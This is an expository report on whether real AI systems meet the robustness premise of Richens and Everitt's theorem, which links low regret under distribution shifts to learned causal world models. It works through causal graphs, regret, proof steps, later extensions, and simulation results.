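# Robustness to distribution shift as the condition for causal world models: does it describe real AI systems?

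## Background: causal models, interventions and regret

Researchers have long disagreed about whether an AI system that keeps performing well when its environment changes must know what causes what in that environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that under certain conditions it must. Their main, demanding condition is that the agent's performance stays within the same small amount of the best achievable under every change in a large class. This report calls this condition the robustness premise. Whether real game-playing programs, robots and language models satisfy it is a separate, empirical question.

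If the theorem applies to such an agent, the agent has a causal world model, meaning information, in any form, that is enough to answer questions about interventions on its environment. The agent does not need to store a diagram, as long as someone could in principle work out the answers from its choices.

### Changes in the environment and changes in the task

A distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent trained on and those it now encounters. For example, one occurs when a spam filter trained on last year's mail sorts this year's.

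A domain shift is a change in how the environment works. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received some treatment. Because the treatment has cured some conditions and caused side effects, the same signs no longer indicate the same illnesses. A task shift is a change in what the agent must achieve while the environment works as before. For example, the same doctor might stay on the original ward but have to pick patients for early discharge instead of intensive care. The theorem is about domain shifts, which it treats as interventions in the causal-modelling sense.

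### Observing a variable and setting it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) explains interventions with a gas grill. The knob and the gas connection determine the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Someone who sees a high flame can infer that the gas is on. Someone who creates a high flame by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match can't infer anything about the gas, though the meat still cooks. Observing a variable gives information about both its causes and its effects. An intervention sets the variable from outside, so the variable no longer depends on its usual causes but still has its usual effects.

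A Bayesian network describes such a system with a graph and some probabilities. Each variable is a node, arrows run between nodes without ever forming a loop, and each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on its parents, meaning the variables with arrows into it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

P(v₁, …, vₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(vᵢ | paᵢ)

Nothing here is causal yet. The network is a *causal* Bayesian network if it also predicts correctly what happens when someone sets variables from outside. Write do(x) for the act of forcing the variables X to take the values x. The prediction then comes from the truncated factorisation formula:

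P(v | do(x)) = ∏ P(vᵢ | paᵢ), taken over the variables outside X, if v agrees with x; otherwise 0

In words, we drop the tables for the variables we set, keep all the other tables, and rule out any outcome in which X has some other value. The substantive assumption is that the intervention leaves those other tables unchanged. For example, kerosene replaces the normal causes of the flame, but it does not change how flames cook meat.

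An invented hospital ward shows why the direction of an arrow in a causal graph matters. Suppose 20% of the patients have an infection, and 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients have a fever. Then 26% of all patients have a fever, and 69% of patients with a fever are infected, compared with 2.7% of those without. We can write these probabilities as P(infection) × P(fever | infection), with the arrow running from infection to fever, or as P(fever) × P(infection | fever), with the arrow reversed. Both products give the same probability for every combination of infection and fever, so patient records alone cannot show which graph is right, however many there are.

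If every patient takes a drug that abolishes fever, the formula for the first graph discards the fever table and leaves the infection rate at 20%. The reversed graph fits the records perfectly, but its formula keeps the table for infection given fever. Since nobody has a fever, it predicts that the infection rate drops to 2.7%, which implies that the drug cures infections.

Observation can sometimes narrow the possibilities further. With three variables X, Y and Z, suppose that X and Z are unrelated overall but become related once Y is known. Given standard assumptions and no hidden common causes, only one graph fits, the one where X and Z both point into Y. But if X and Z are related overall and become unrelated once Y is known, three graphs fit equally well, including a chain through Y and its reverse. Knowing which variable came first in time can settle which graph is right, and so can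 certain assumptions about the shape of the random noise when the quantities are continuous. *Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025) defines causal inference as the study of the consequences of interventions, and adds that it requires assumptions beyond those needed for analysing associations.

### Interventions, policies and regret

The fever drug is a hard intervention: it forces a variable to one fixed value. Richens and Everitt work with a somewhat wider class, local interventions, which change a single variable by a fixed rule v ↦ f(v) that looks at no other variable. A drug that lowers every patient's temperature by one degree is local, and so is moving an object ten centimetres to the left in a robot's workspace. A hard intervention is the case where f returns the same value whatever goes in. Formally, the new probability of a value v is the sum of the old probabilities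 of all the values that f sends to v:

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), taken over all v′ with f(v′) = v

Local interventions are restricted to rules that depend on no other variable because such rules fit every possible graph. A change that makes infection depend on fever, by contrast, creates a loop if fever already depends on infection, and the graph no longer makes sense. One therefore has to know which way the arrow runs to know whether that change is possible. With local interventions, a proof that agents must learn the graph can avoid implicitly assuming that somebody already knows it.

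A mixture of interventions picks one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities. If a coin toss decides whether each patient gets the fever drug, the mixture is half "abolish the fever" and half "do nothing". Adding random noise to a sensor reading is also a mixture, because each possible error shifts the reading by a different constant. The probability of an outcome under the mixture is the weighted average of its probabilities under the separate interventions: P(v | σ*) = Σᵢ pᵢ P(v | σᵢ).

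The remaining terms come from decision theory. A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives the probability of each decision in the light of what the agent observes. Utility, U, is a number that scores the result, and it depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best possible policy, π*, in the same environment:

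δ = E^π*[U] − E^π[U]

Regret compares an agent's performance with the best possible performance in the same environment. After a shift, an agent's score may fall both because the new situation is harder and because the agent fails to make the best of it, but regret measures only that failure. For example, if fog makes driving harder for every possible driver, a car that drives worse in fog has not necessarily incurred any regret.

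In the ward example, suppose treating an infected patient scores 10, treating a healthy one scores −1, and leaving a patient alone scores 0. Two doctors have seen the same records, but one believes that infection causes fever and the other believes that fever causes infection. Under normal conditions both treat only patients with fever, which is the best policy available, so both have zero regret. Then every patient gets the fever drug, and both doctors know it. The first still expects 20% of the patients to be infected and treats everyone, for an average of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 per patient. The second expects 2.7% to be infected, treats nobody and scores 0. The second doctor's regret is therefore 1.2 per patient, entirely because that doctor's causal model has the arrow between infection and fever backwards.

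Zero regret under one shift does not prove much about a doctor's causal beliefs, though. A third doctor with no opinion about causes, who treats everybody when anything unusual happens, would also have zero regret here. That habit would fail under other shifts, such as the introduction of a drug that clears most of the infections. The robustness premise therefore requires low regret across a large class of interventions.

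### Association, intervention and counterfactual

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels. The lowest is association, P(y | x) ("How likely is a disease, given a symptom?"). The second is intervention, P(y | do(x)) ("If I take aspirin, will my headache go?"). The highest is the counterfactual ("Was it the aspirin that stopped my headache?"). A model that can be used to answer questions at one level can also be used to answer questions at the levels below it, but the reverse does not hold.

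*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) made the failure precise. Its causal hierarchy theorem states that for almost all systems, data from one level leave questions at higher levels open. "Almost all" means that the exceptions form a set of measure zero, like a single point on a dartboard. Neither more data of the same kind nor more computing power would answer those questions. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan for this is "no causes in, no causes out".

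The difference between an intervention and a counterfactual is easier to miss than the difference between an observation and an intervention. Suppose a patient did not recover, and nobody knows whether she took the drug. How likely is it that she would have recovered with it? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the overall recovery rate among treated patients is the wrong answer, because her failure to recover makes it less likely that she took the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system. The right answer requires a model of how individual cases respond, usually a set of equations with hidden factors for each individual. A causal Bayesian network covers interventions but not counterfactuals, and the same is true of the causal world model in Richens and Everitt's theorem.

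The hierarchy limits what a learner can get from watching alone, so it doesn't put all machine learning on the bottom level. Bareinboim and colleagues place ordinary learning from a fixed dataset under association, but they place reinforcement learning, where an agent acts and sees the results, under intervention. Pearl likewise remarks that a child learns the effects of interventions by playing with things.

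### The older dispute over internal models

The idea that good control requires a model goes back at least to Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They considered a regulator that responds to the state of a system, where the state and the response together determine an outcome. An optimal regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimises the outcome's entropy. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, and they called this fixed mapping a model. This definition of a model requires very little. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator can satisfy the theorem even if it makes the same response whatever the system does. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, adds that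 the proof assumes the regulator knows the system's state perfectly, so merely copying the state would count as modelling it. The title of Conant and Ashby's paper also claims more than they proved, since they allowed that some optimal regulators are not models and described these as "unnecessarily complex".

Later work tried to repair the theorem in different ways. In *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's description as much as to the regulator. Wentworth got a stronger result for a different problem, in which the agent must decide what information to keep before it learns which of many "games" it will have to play, and is penalized for the information it keeps. If the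 games are varied enough, an optimal agent has to keep exactly the probabilities that the evidence supports for the state of the system. The agent therefore needs a model because of the variety of demands it may face later. Richens and Everitt's theorem has a similar structure, with shifts in place of games, and they present it as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposite side in his 1991 paper "Intelligence without representation". He argued that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can come from loops of perception and action with no explicit internal representation. Brooks later remarked, in a passage reproduced in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, that critics often read this as a rejection of representation of any kind. In *General agents contain world models*,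 Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) concede that the success of agents built without explicit models largely supports Brooks's view, but they also cite growing evidence that such agents learn implicit models.

Pearl holds nearly the opposite view to Brooks. He argues that human-level AI cannot emerge from "model-blind" learning alone, and that robustness to a changed environment requires a causal model because associations do not reveal which mechanisms have changed. Part of his 2018 case is out of date. He wrote that no learning machine then in operation could answer a question like "What if we ban cigarettes?", but any chatbot will now answer it at length, whatever it bases the answer on. A more serious problem is that his argument about robustness shows only that data without assumptions are not enough. Every learning system makes assumptions, and Richens and Everitt note that those built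 into deep learning are far more varied than statements about causes. In many real settings, those assumptions might be enough for low regret without any causal knowledge. Ruling that out requires an argument that starts from how well the agent performs and assumes nothing about how it achieves that performance.

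## What the theorem requires, and how an agent's choices reveal causal structure

Richens and Everitt treat the agent as a black box. Someone describes a change in the environment, the agent returns a policy for the changed environment, and how it arrived at that policy is irrelevant. They call this idealised agent a policy oracle. Formally, it is a map σ ↦ π_σ(d | pa_D), where σ describes the shift, d is a decision, and pa_D is whatever the agent observes before deciding. The agent is δ-optimal if

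E^π_σ[U] ≥ E^π*_σ[U] − δ, for every shift σ in a class Σ

where π*_σ is the best policy for the same shifted environment. This inequality is the robustness premise. An agent that chooses perfectly under 999 shifts and terribly under one does not satisfy it.

The proof works by describing one shift after another to such an agent and looking for the point at which its decision changes. For example, in an invented clinic, patients may carry a bacterium (X = 1) that can cause an inflammation (Y = 1). Sixty percent of patients are carriers, and 80% of carriers have the inflammation, compared with 20% of non-carriers. The agent observes nothing about the patient and must either treat or wait. Treating earns a reward of 1 if the patient is inflamed at that moment and 0 otherwise, while waiting always earns 0.5. Without a shift, 56% of patients are inflamed, so treating is slightly better.

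### The conditions

The theorem is about what Richens and Everitt call a causal influence diagram, a causal Bayesian network with one extra node for the agent's decision and another for its utility. Each environment variable takes finitely many values, and the list of variables includes anything that influences two of them. The agent may observe some or none of these variables. Someone reconstructing the network from the agent's choices is assumed to know the list and the utility function, but none of the probabilities or arrows.

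The class Σ contains every local intervention on every variable, hidden or observed, and every combination and mixture of these interventions. In the clinic, the agent has to choose well when a vaccine eliminates the bacterium, when an epidemic spreads it to everyone, when a drug clears up all inflammation, and when any of these happens to a random 37% of patients. Richens and Everitt, who presented the theorem in 2024, used the example of a medical assistant trained on data from people who take painkillers when they feel ill. The assistant then has to advise someone who always takes painkillers because of recurring headaches. To interpret that person's symptoms correctly, it has to account for how painkillers affect those symptoms.

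Σ also includes masking, which hides some of the agent's usual observations. Masking doesn't really fit the definition of a local intervention, since it changes what the agent sees rather than the variable itself, but Richens and Everitt count it as one and the proof relies on it.

This class is very large, because fixing all the variables at once and mixing the results can produce any joint distribution over them. Those shifts require little of the agent, since their description already contains the whole distribution. Shifts that fix some variables and leave others to respond are more demanding. If the agent learns only that everyone now carries the bacterium, it has to work out the proportion of inflamed patients itself.

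Two conditions concern the task. First, the task must be "unmediated", meaning that the decision doesn't affect anything else that affects the utility. Labelling a photograph is unmediated, because the label doesn't change what was photographed. Most control problems are mediated, because a robot's movements change the state that determines its later reward. Richens and Everitt adopted this restriction mainly to simplify the proofs, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since proved a version that allows mediated decisions. Second, the task must show domain dependence, meaning that at least two distributions over the environment have different best policies. If waiting in the clinic had a utility of 2, it would be the best choice under any shift, and an agent could be perfectly robust while knowing nothing.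 Domain dependence also fails if the agent observes everything that directly affects the utility, because the same rule for responding to its observations is then best under every distribution.

The theorem holds for "almost all" environments in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem, meaning that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of possible probabilities and utilities. Richens and Everitt give an example in which X affects only how widely Y spreads around zero, never its average, and the utility is the decision plus Y. Changing X then doesn't change any expected utility, so even a perfectly robust agent has no reason to know that X affects Y. Such exceptions occur only when the probabilities and utilities balance exactly. In the proof, each corresponds to a solution of a non-trivial polynomial equation in these quantities, and the solutions of such an equation have zero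 volume.

### The three theorems

Theorem 1 covers agents with zero regret. For almost all environments that meet the conditions, the agent's policies under all the shifts in Σ determine the causal graph and joint distribution over every direct or indirect cause of the utility. These causes include the agent's own observations, which affect the utility through its decision.

Theorem 2 allows regret of up to δ. The policies then determine an approximate model, whose probabilities P′ satisfy

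|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error bound γ(δ) is zero when δ is zero, and it grows linearly with δ as long as δ is small compared with the best achievable utility. The approximate graph contains no false arrows, but it may omit true ones where the causal influence is weak.

Theorem 3 proves the converse, that anyone with the exact causal model can work out the best policy under any shift, local or not, that replaces some of the probability tables. This was already known for exact models. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, regret grows linearly in ε. Theorem 3 also holds for any utility function over the modelled variables, so an agent that is robust in pursuing one goal has enough information to pursue others that depend on the same variables.

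### Reading a probability off a decision

Suppose an observer wants to know how often carriers in the clinic become inflamed. The observer tells the agent that each patient will undergo do(X = 1) with probability q, and do(Y = 0) otherwise. At q = 0 nobody is inflamed, so the agent waits. At q = 1 everyone is a carrier and 80% are inflamed, so it treats. In general, the chance of inflammation is 0.8q, so the expected reward is 0.8q for treating and 0.5 for waiting. The best choice changes from waiting to treating at q = 0.625, where the two rewards are equal.

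The observer doesn't know the figure of 0.8, but knows the payoffs and sees the agent's decision flip at 0.625, which is enough to calculate 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. The observer can use the intervention do(Y = 0) as a reference because its consequences for the agent follow from the payoffs alone.

Now suppose the arrow runs from Y to X instead, with the same patient records. Giving everyone the bacterium then has no effect on inflammation, which stays at 56%. The best choice now flips at q = 0.5/0.56, or about 0.893. Two agents that have seen the same records but disagree about the arrow therefore make different choices whenever q lies between 0.625 and 0.893, and one of them is wrong. If X really does cause Y, the agent that believes Y causes X loses up to 0.21 per patient.

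To confirm that X affects Y, the observer repeats the procedure with do(X = 0). The agent waits under that intervention, so the yardstick must now be an intervention that makes it treat, do(Y = 1). Because the example's numbers are symmetrical, the agent's choice flips at 0.625 again, but this now implies that the probability of inflammation is 1 − 0.5/0.625 = 0.2. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 raises that probability from 20% to 80%, so X is a cause of Y. If Y caused X instead, the probability would have been 56% in both cases.

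The general formula for the flip point is

q_crit = 1 / (1 − Q/Δ₀)

Here Δ₀ is the advantage, under the yardstick intervention, of the best decision over its rival, and Q is the same difference under the intervention of interest. In the clinic, Δ₀ = 0.5 − 0 and Q = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the flip point is 1/1.6 = 0.625. Richens and Everitt estimate the flip point by drawing many random values of q and counting how often the agent makes the decision that is best under the yardstick intervention. Expected utility is linear in q, so once an optimal agent abandons a decision, it never returns to it at a higher q.

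Decision theorists have long inferred people's beliefs from their choices. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *Subjective Causality*, did this for causal beliefs. They proved that if a person's preferences among interventions obey certain axioms, then there is a causal model, with probabilities and utilities, under which she always prefers the intervention with the higher expected utility. They also worked out when that model is unique. Her model may still be quite wrong about the world. Richens and Everitt's result uses a regret bound to rule out such a model for robust agents. An agent whose decision flips at 0.893 in a clinic where X causes Y has revealed a causal belief, but its losses are too large for it to count as robust.

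### Working back from the utility

The prevalence of the bacterium is still unknown, and it doesn't appear in the payoffs at all. To find it, the observer mixes "no change" with do(Y = 0). The flip at 0.893 shows that 56% of patients are normally inflamed. If p is the proportion of carriers, then 0.56 = 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), so

p = (0.56 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.6

The agent's decisions about treating an inflammation reveal how common the bacterium is, even though neither the agent nor the observer has tested anyone for it.

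The full proof repeats this step, starting with the variables that affect the utility directly and moving back one cause at a time. At each stage the observer fixes every variable that isn't on the path being studied. If the next variable has more than two values, a local intervention leaves one value alone and merges all the others into one, so only one probability is unknown. To find a variable's parents, the observer holds everything else fixed and changes one candidate at a time. Symptoms and other variables that matter only because the agent observes them need a slightly different step, in which the observer masks all but one of the agent's observations.

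The causal structure that an agent's choices reveal is limited to causes of the utility. In the clinic with the reversed arrow, the bacterium (X) has no effect on the payoffs and the agent never observes it. The agent's choices would show that the bacterium doesn't cause inflammation, but not how much inflammation encourages the bacterium, because an agent could be perfectly robust there without knowing how large that effect is.

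The theorem implies that if the training data don't determine the direction of a causal arrow, no learning method can guarantee low regret under all the shifts, because the direction could be worked out from policies with that guarantee. Patient records alone don't determine the direction. Richens and Everitt mention that this limit can be overcome with further assumptions about how the data arise or with some data from the changed environment, even without labels. For example, if an intervention on Y also changes how often X occurs, then Y must be a cause of X.

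### What a little regret hides

If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, it may choose either option whenever the payoffs of treating and waiting differ by no more than 0.05. Its flip can then lie anywhere from q = 0.5625 to q = 0.6875, so the observer's estimate of the inflammation rate among carriers can be anything from about 0.73 to 0.89, while the true rate is 0.8. In general, the flip can move by a fraction δ/Δ₀ in either direction, which is 10% here.

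The arrow from X to Y still appears, because the same allowance puts the estimate for non-carriers between 0.11 and 0.27, far from the estimate for carriers. Richens and Everitt's procedure draws an arrow only if the ranges of possible values for different settings of the cause don't overlap, so the approximate graph contains no false arrows.

An agent can meet its regret bound without representing a weak link. Suppose that 58% of carriers and 54% of non-carriers are inflamed, and that an agent ignores the bacterium and always assumes a 56% chance of inflammation. Its estimate is off by at most two percentage points under any shift in Σ, so its regret never exceeds 0.02. It therefore satisfies a bound of 0.05, and further testing will not change that. In this clinic, an agent can ignore any link whose strength is at most twice its regret bound.

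Weak causal links also make it harder to learn about the variables upstream of them. With inflammation rates of 58% and 54%, the formula for the prevalence of the bacterium divides by 0.04 instead of 0.6. An error of 0.01 in the overall inflammation rate then causes an error of 0.25 in the estimated proportion of carriers. Under Theorem 2, errors grow linearly with regret, but the slope depends on the environment and can be very steep.

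This makes "almost all" less reassuring, because near-exceptions also matter at any regret above zero, and they have volume even though the exact exceptions have none. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data face the same difficulty with the faithfulness assumption, which rules out influences that cancel exactly. Violations of faithfulness have zero volume, but *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) argues that methods with uniform guarantees need something close to a stronger assumption, which keeps dependencies a fixed distance away from cancelling. *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* (2012) shows that such a margin also excludes a region around each surface of exact violations, and that this region has positive volume. In its simulations, the total excluded volume increased significantly as the graphs gained more cycles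 (loops, ignoring the direction of the arrows). These results are about learning from data, not from policies, but they suggest that near-exceptions may be common in densely connected environments.

There may be more conditions than the statement of Theorem 2 mentions. A walk-through on the online forum LessWrong, *proof explained for robust agents learn causal world model*, identifies three that the proof seems to assume silently:

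- The agent doesn't randomise, even when its regret is above zero.
- Its regret stays below δ in every situation it can observe, and not just on average over those situations.
- Its decisions switch at slightly shifted versions of the optimal flip points, and not in some more complicated pattern.

With only two options, randomising and complicated switching do little harm, since the agent can deviate only within the range of q that the regret bound already allows. The requirement that the bound hold in every observed situation is more serious. An agent with an average regret of 0.05 could be as wrong as possible in a situation that arises 5% of the time. This affects only part of the proof. For variables that influence the utility by some route other than the agent's decision, the observer masks everything the agent sees, so there is only one situation to consider. But for symptoms and similar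 clues, a bound on average regret isn't enough. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, also reads the theorem as requiring a worst-case bound and deterministic policies, and derives a world model from average regret in a different setting.

### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden binary variables, X and Y, with random probabilities, a random arrow between them, and a random utility function for choosing between two decisions. They suggest thinking of X and Y as two diseases that nobody can observe directly but that doctors can cure. A doctor decides whether to give pain relief, whose benefit depends on which diseases the patient has. An outsider could learn how the diseases are related by curing one or the other and watching how the doctor's prescriptions change.

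The regret bound is expressed as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a bound of 30%, the procedure still found the right arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% by chance. Errors in the arrow and in the probabilities both increased with regret, but apparently less than proportionally. An agent that generalises only moderately well can therefore reveal a good deal of causal structure.

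Two features of the test make this result less impressive. With two variables, there is only one arrow to find, and there are no long chains of causes along which errors could accumulate. It was also unusually easy to infer causal structure from the simulated agent's choices, because it picked at random whenever both decisions satisfied the regret bound. In the clinic, such an agent would choose at random for every q between 0.5625 and 0.6875, and the estimated point where its decision flips would still average 0.625. An overcautious agent that always waits in that range has the same worst-case regret, but its decision always flips at 0.6875, and repeating the test won't correct the resulting estimate of 0.73. If trained agents make consistent errors of this sort, the simulation understates how much their regret obscures the causal structure.

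### What it means to have learned a causal model

Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent "has learned" a causal model. They prove that its policy is "informationally equivalent" to one, meaning that someone could use the agent's policies under all the shifts to answer any question about associations or interventions that they could answer using the model. They infer that robust control requires "understanding" in this sense.

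The obvious objection is that the result concerns the agent's behaviour, while "world model" suggests something about its internal structure. The proof shows that an outsider can build a causal graph by questioning the agent, but not that the agent contains such a graph or consults one when it decides. The outsider also chooses the variables. One observer might ask about infections and fevers, and another about white cell counts and body temperature. If the agent is robust to interventions on both sets, the observers will get different graphs from the same agent.

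An agent that stores a table of shifts, with a policy for each, illustrates the objection. For mixtures of do(X = 1) and do(Y = 0) in the clinic, it can keep regret within 0.05 with nine rows by rounding q to the nearest eighth and reading off "treat" or "wait". By Theorem 2's standard, an agent with a sufficiently complete table has learned an approximate causal model. Zero regret requires more than a finite list of cases, since q can take any value. The agent must then know the exact q at which the best action changes, which amounts to having the probability itself in another form.

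Another LessWrong post, *ruling out lookup tables*, explains why behaviour alone can't exclude a lookup table. A table can reproduce any finite set of inputs and outputs, so ruling one out requires knowing that the program is too small to hold it. In the post's example, a program of a million bits appears to add a thousand zeros to whatever string it receives. After about 31,500 correct answers, a table of those answers would be too large to fit in the program.

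The same reasoning makes a table implausible in any sizeable environment. A binary variable allows four local interventions: leave it alone, reverse it, set it to 0 or set it to 1. Twenty binary variables allow 4²⁰ combinations, about 1.1 trillion, before counting mixtures of interventions. A causal network in which each variable has at most three parents needs no more than 160 probabilities to cover them all. A compact agent that satisfied the premise in such an environment would have to exploit some regularity in it. But there are many possible designs between a table and an explicit graph, and agents that behave identically across Σ may behave differently outside it. The theorem doesn't indicate where in a network's internals a causal model would be or what it would look like.

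*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, including Richens and Everitt, 2026) turns the premise into a definition. The paper studies how to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows about things its developers can't observe. It defines an agent as a policy oracle and calls it "robustly capable" only if its policy is optimal under every distributional shift, which means zero regret. In one example, an AI that answers questions about the weather learns that a station's wind gauge has jammed at "no wind". A robustly capable agent stops repeating the reading and estimates the wind from the station's other measurements. Perfect agents are a reasonable assumption in an impossibility proof, but Richens and Everitt wrote in 2024 that realistic systems won't be optimal.

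Applying Theorem 2 to a real system would require evidence about its behaviour under changes to every cause of its utility, including hidden causes and combinations its designers never thought to test. It would also require knowing the system's worst regret across all those changes and, for some variables, in every situation the system can observe. That is harder to obtain than an average score, because regret depends on what the best possible policy would have achieved. The policy oracle also receives an exact description of each shift, including the mixing probabilities, whereas real agents usually have to work out what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that adapting without the description is strictly harder, so an agent that manages it also satisfies the premise.

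## What still follows when the premise holds only in part

An agent may fall short of the robustness premise because its actions change its environment, because its regret is low only on average, or because its developers tested it on new goals but never in a new environment. Theorems from 2025 and 2026 each relax some of the original conditions. In every case an observer can still extract something from the agent's choices, though not always a causal graph.

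### Decisions that change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the original theorem to mediated decisions, such as a driver's choice to change lanes, which affects what other drivers do. An earlier, shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), illustrates the idea with an example. An agent chooses D, which may influence X, which in turn influences Y. All three are 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 if D equals Y. (The paper defines the utility as "D AND Y", but its arithmetic fits this rule instead.) An observer wants to know p, the probability that Y = 0 when X = 0. The observer tells the agent that someone will force X to 0 with probability q, and will otherwise force Y to 1. Either way, the decision can no longer influence Y, so the problem is unmediated again. Choosing 0 earns pq on average and choosing 1 earns (1 − p)q + (1 − q), which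 are equal when q = 1/(2p). In the example, the agent's choice changes at q = 5/7, so p is 0.7. Repeating the procedure with X = 1 gives 0.1 instead of 0.7, so X is a cause of Y.

The general algorithm works backwards from the utility, as the original proof does, but it needs more prior knowledge. In the short paper, the observer must already know which variables the decision directly affects and what else affects them, and the algorithm returns no probabilities for those variables. Applied to a warehouse robot, it could recover how the rest of the warehouse works, but not how far a box moves when the robot pushes it. The algorithm also requires agents with zero regret, and Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the extension to bounded regret as work in progress.

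The same method works if several agents share an environment. The observer gives every other agent a fixed policy and treats its decisions as ordinary variables. One robust agent's choices can then reveal the model, which the observer can use to calculate the best policies for the other agents. The later paper states conditions under which this works, and applies the results to sequential tasks in which the agent sees only part of the environment's state.

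### New goals instead of new environments

Richens and colleagues kept the environment fixed and varied the goals, so their result is about task shifts. The environment has finitely many states, and taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent always sees the current state and can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

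Here δ is a proportion. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. If a deterministic agent meets this condition for some n greater than 1, an observer can work out every transition probability P from its choices, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most about 0.07 if δ = 0.1, and about 0.22 if δ = 0.9. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could must therefore have learned a good deal about the environment, as long as it maintains that success rate on long sequences of subgoals.

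Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a part half the time. An observer lets the robot choose between two ways to succeed: press a red button and then pick up the part in at most k of the next 50 attempts, or press a blue button and then pick it up in more than k. Each attempt counts as two subgoals and the button as one, so the depth is 101. As k rises, the red option becomes easier. A perfect agent switches from blue to red at k = 25, and 25/50 is the gripper's success rate. An agent with δ = 0.1 has to switch at the same point, because at k = 24 the red option has a 44% chance of success, which is less than the required nine-tenths of the blue option's 56%. An agent with δ = 0.9 may switch anywhere from k = 20 to k = 30, which gives an estimate between 0.4 and 0.6. The theorem's bound is looser because it has to cover every combination of P, n and δ.

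The bound is less informative about rare events. If P = 0.01, it allows an error of about 0.015 at the same depth with δ = 0.1. That error is larger than P, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

An agent's choices reveal none of these probabilities when it must achieve each goal on its next move. Suppose an agent wants a door open immediately and has two levers that might open it. It needs to know which lever works more often, but it makes the same choice whether the levers work 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%. Richens and colleagues proved that even perfect choices on all goals of this kind are compatible with any value of any single transition probability. Their proof uses environments where every action has the same effects, so no choice can be wrong.

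This is consistent with the original theorem, where a single decision to treat or wait was enough to reveal a probability because the observer could compare it with a known mixing probability that they varied. In the gripper example, the count of successes out of 50 serves the same purpose. With a one-step goal in a fixed environment, the observer has nothing to compare the unknown probability with.

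Richens and colleagues also ran an experiment, in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, with ten agents for each amount of experience. The recovery procedure then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. These are some of the average errors:

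| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

At every level of experience, the agents failed some goals completely, so no bound with δ below 1 held and the theorem guaranteed nothing. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a fairly low average error. An error of 0.03 is small if the average covers only an action's possible outcomes, whose average probability is at least 0.2. But if it also covers impossible outcomes, as the paper's description suggests, guessing zero everywhere would give an average error of only 0.05.

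The agents in this experiment were also model-based. Each built an explicit model from its experience and planned with it, so there was certainly a model to find. Questions deeper than about 50 subgoals barely improved the estimates, probably because the procedure had by then recovered the agent's own model, including its mistakes. The experiment is good evidence that the procedure tolerates uneven performance, but much weaker evidence that an agent trained without an explicit model would contain one.

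### Agents that randomise or see only part of the state

Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random, which the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't allow. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents, provided that δ is below 1/2. To see why this limit is needed, suppose the robot tosses a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons. The two options' chances of success always add up to 100%, so the robot succeeds half the time on average. No agent can do more than twice as well, so the robot satisfies δ = 1/2 on every question of this kind, but its choices reveal nothing about the gripper.

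Below that limit, the error after n attempts is at most

√(2P(1 − P)L/n) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ))

For P = 0.5 and 50 attempts, the error bound is about 0.12 at δ = 0.1 and 0.18 at δ = 0.4, compared with 0.07 and 0.09 for deterministic agents. An agent that randomises can have a somewhat less accurate model of its environment and still meet the same performance bound, but for a fixed δ the error still shrinks to zero as n grows.

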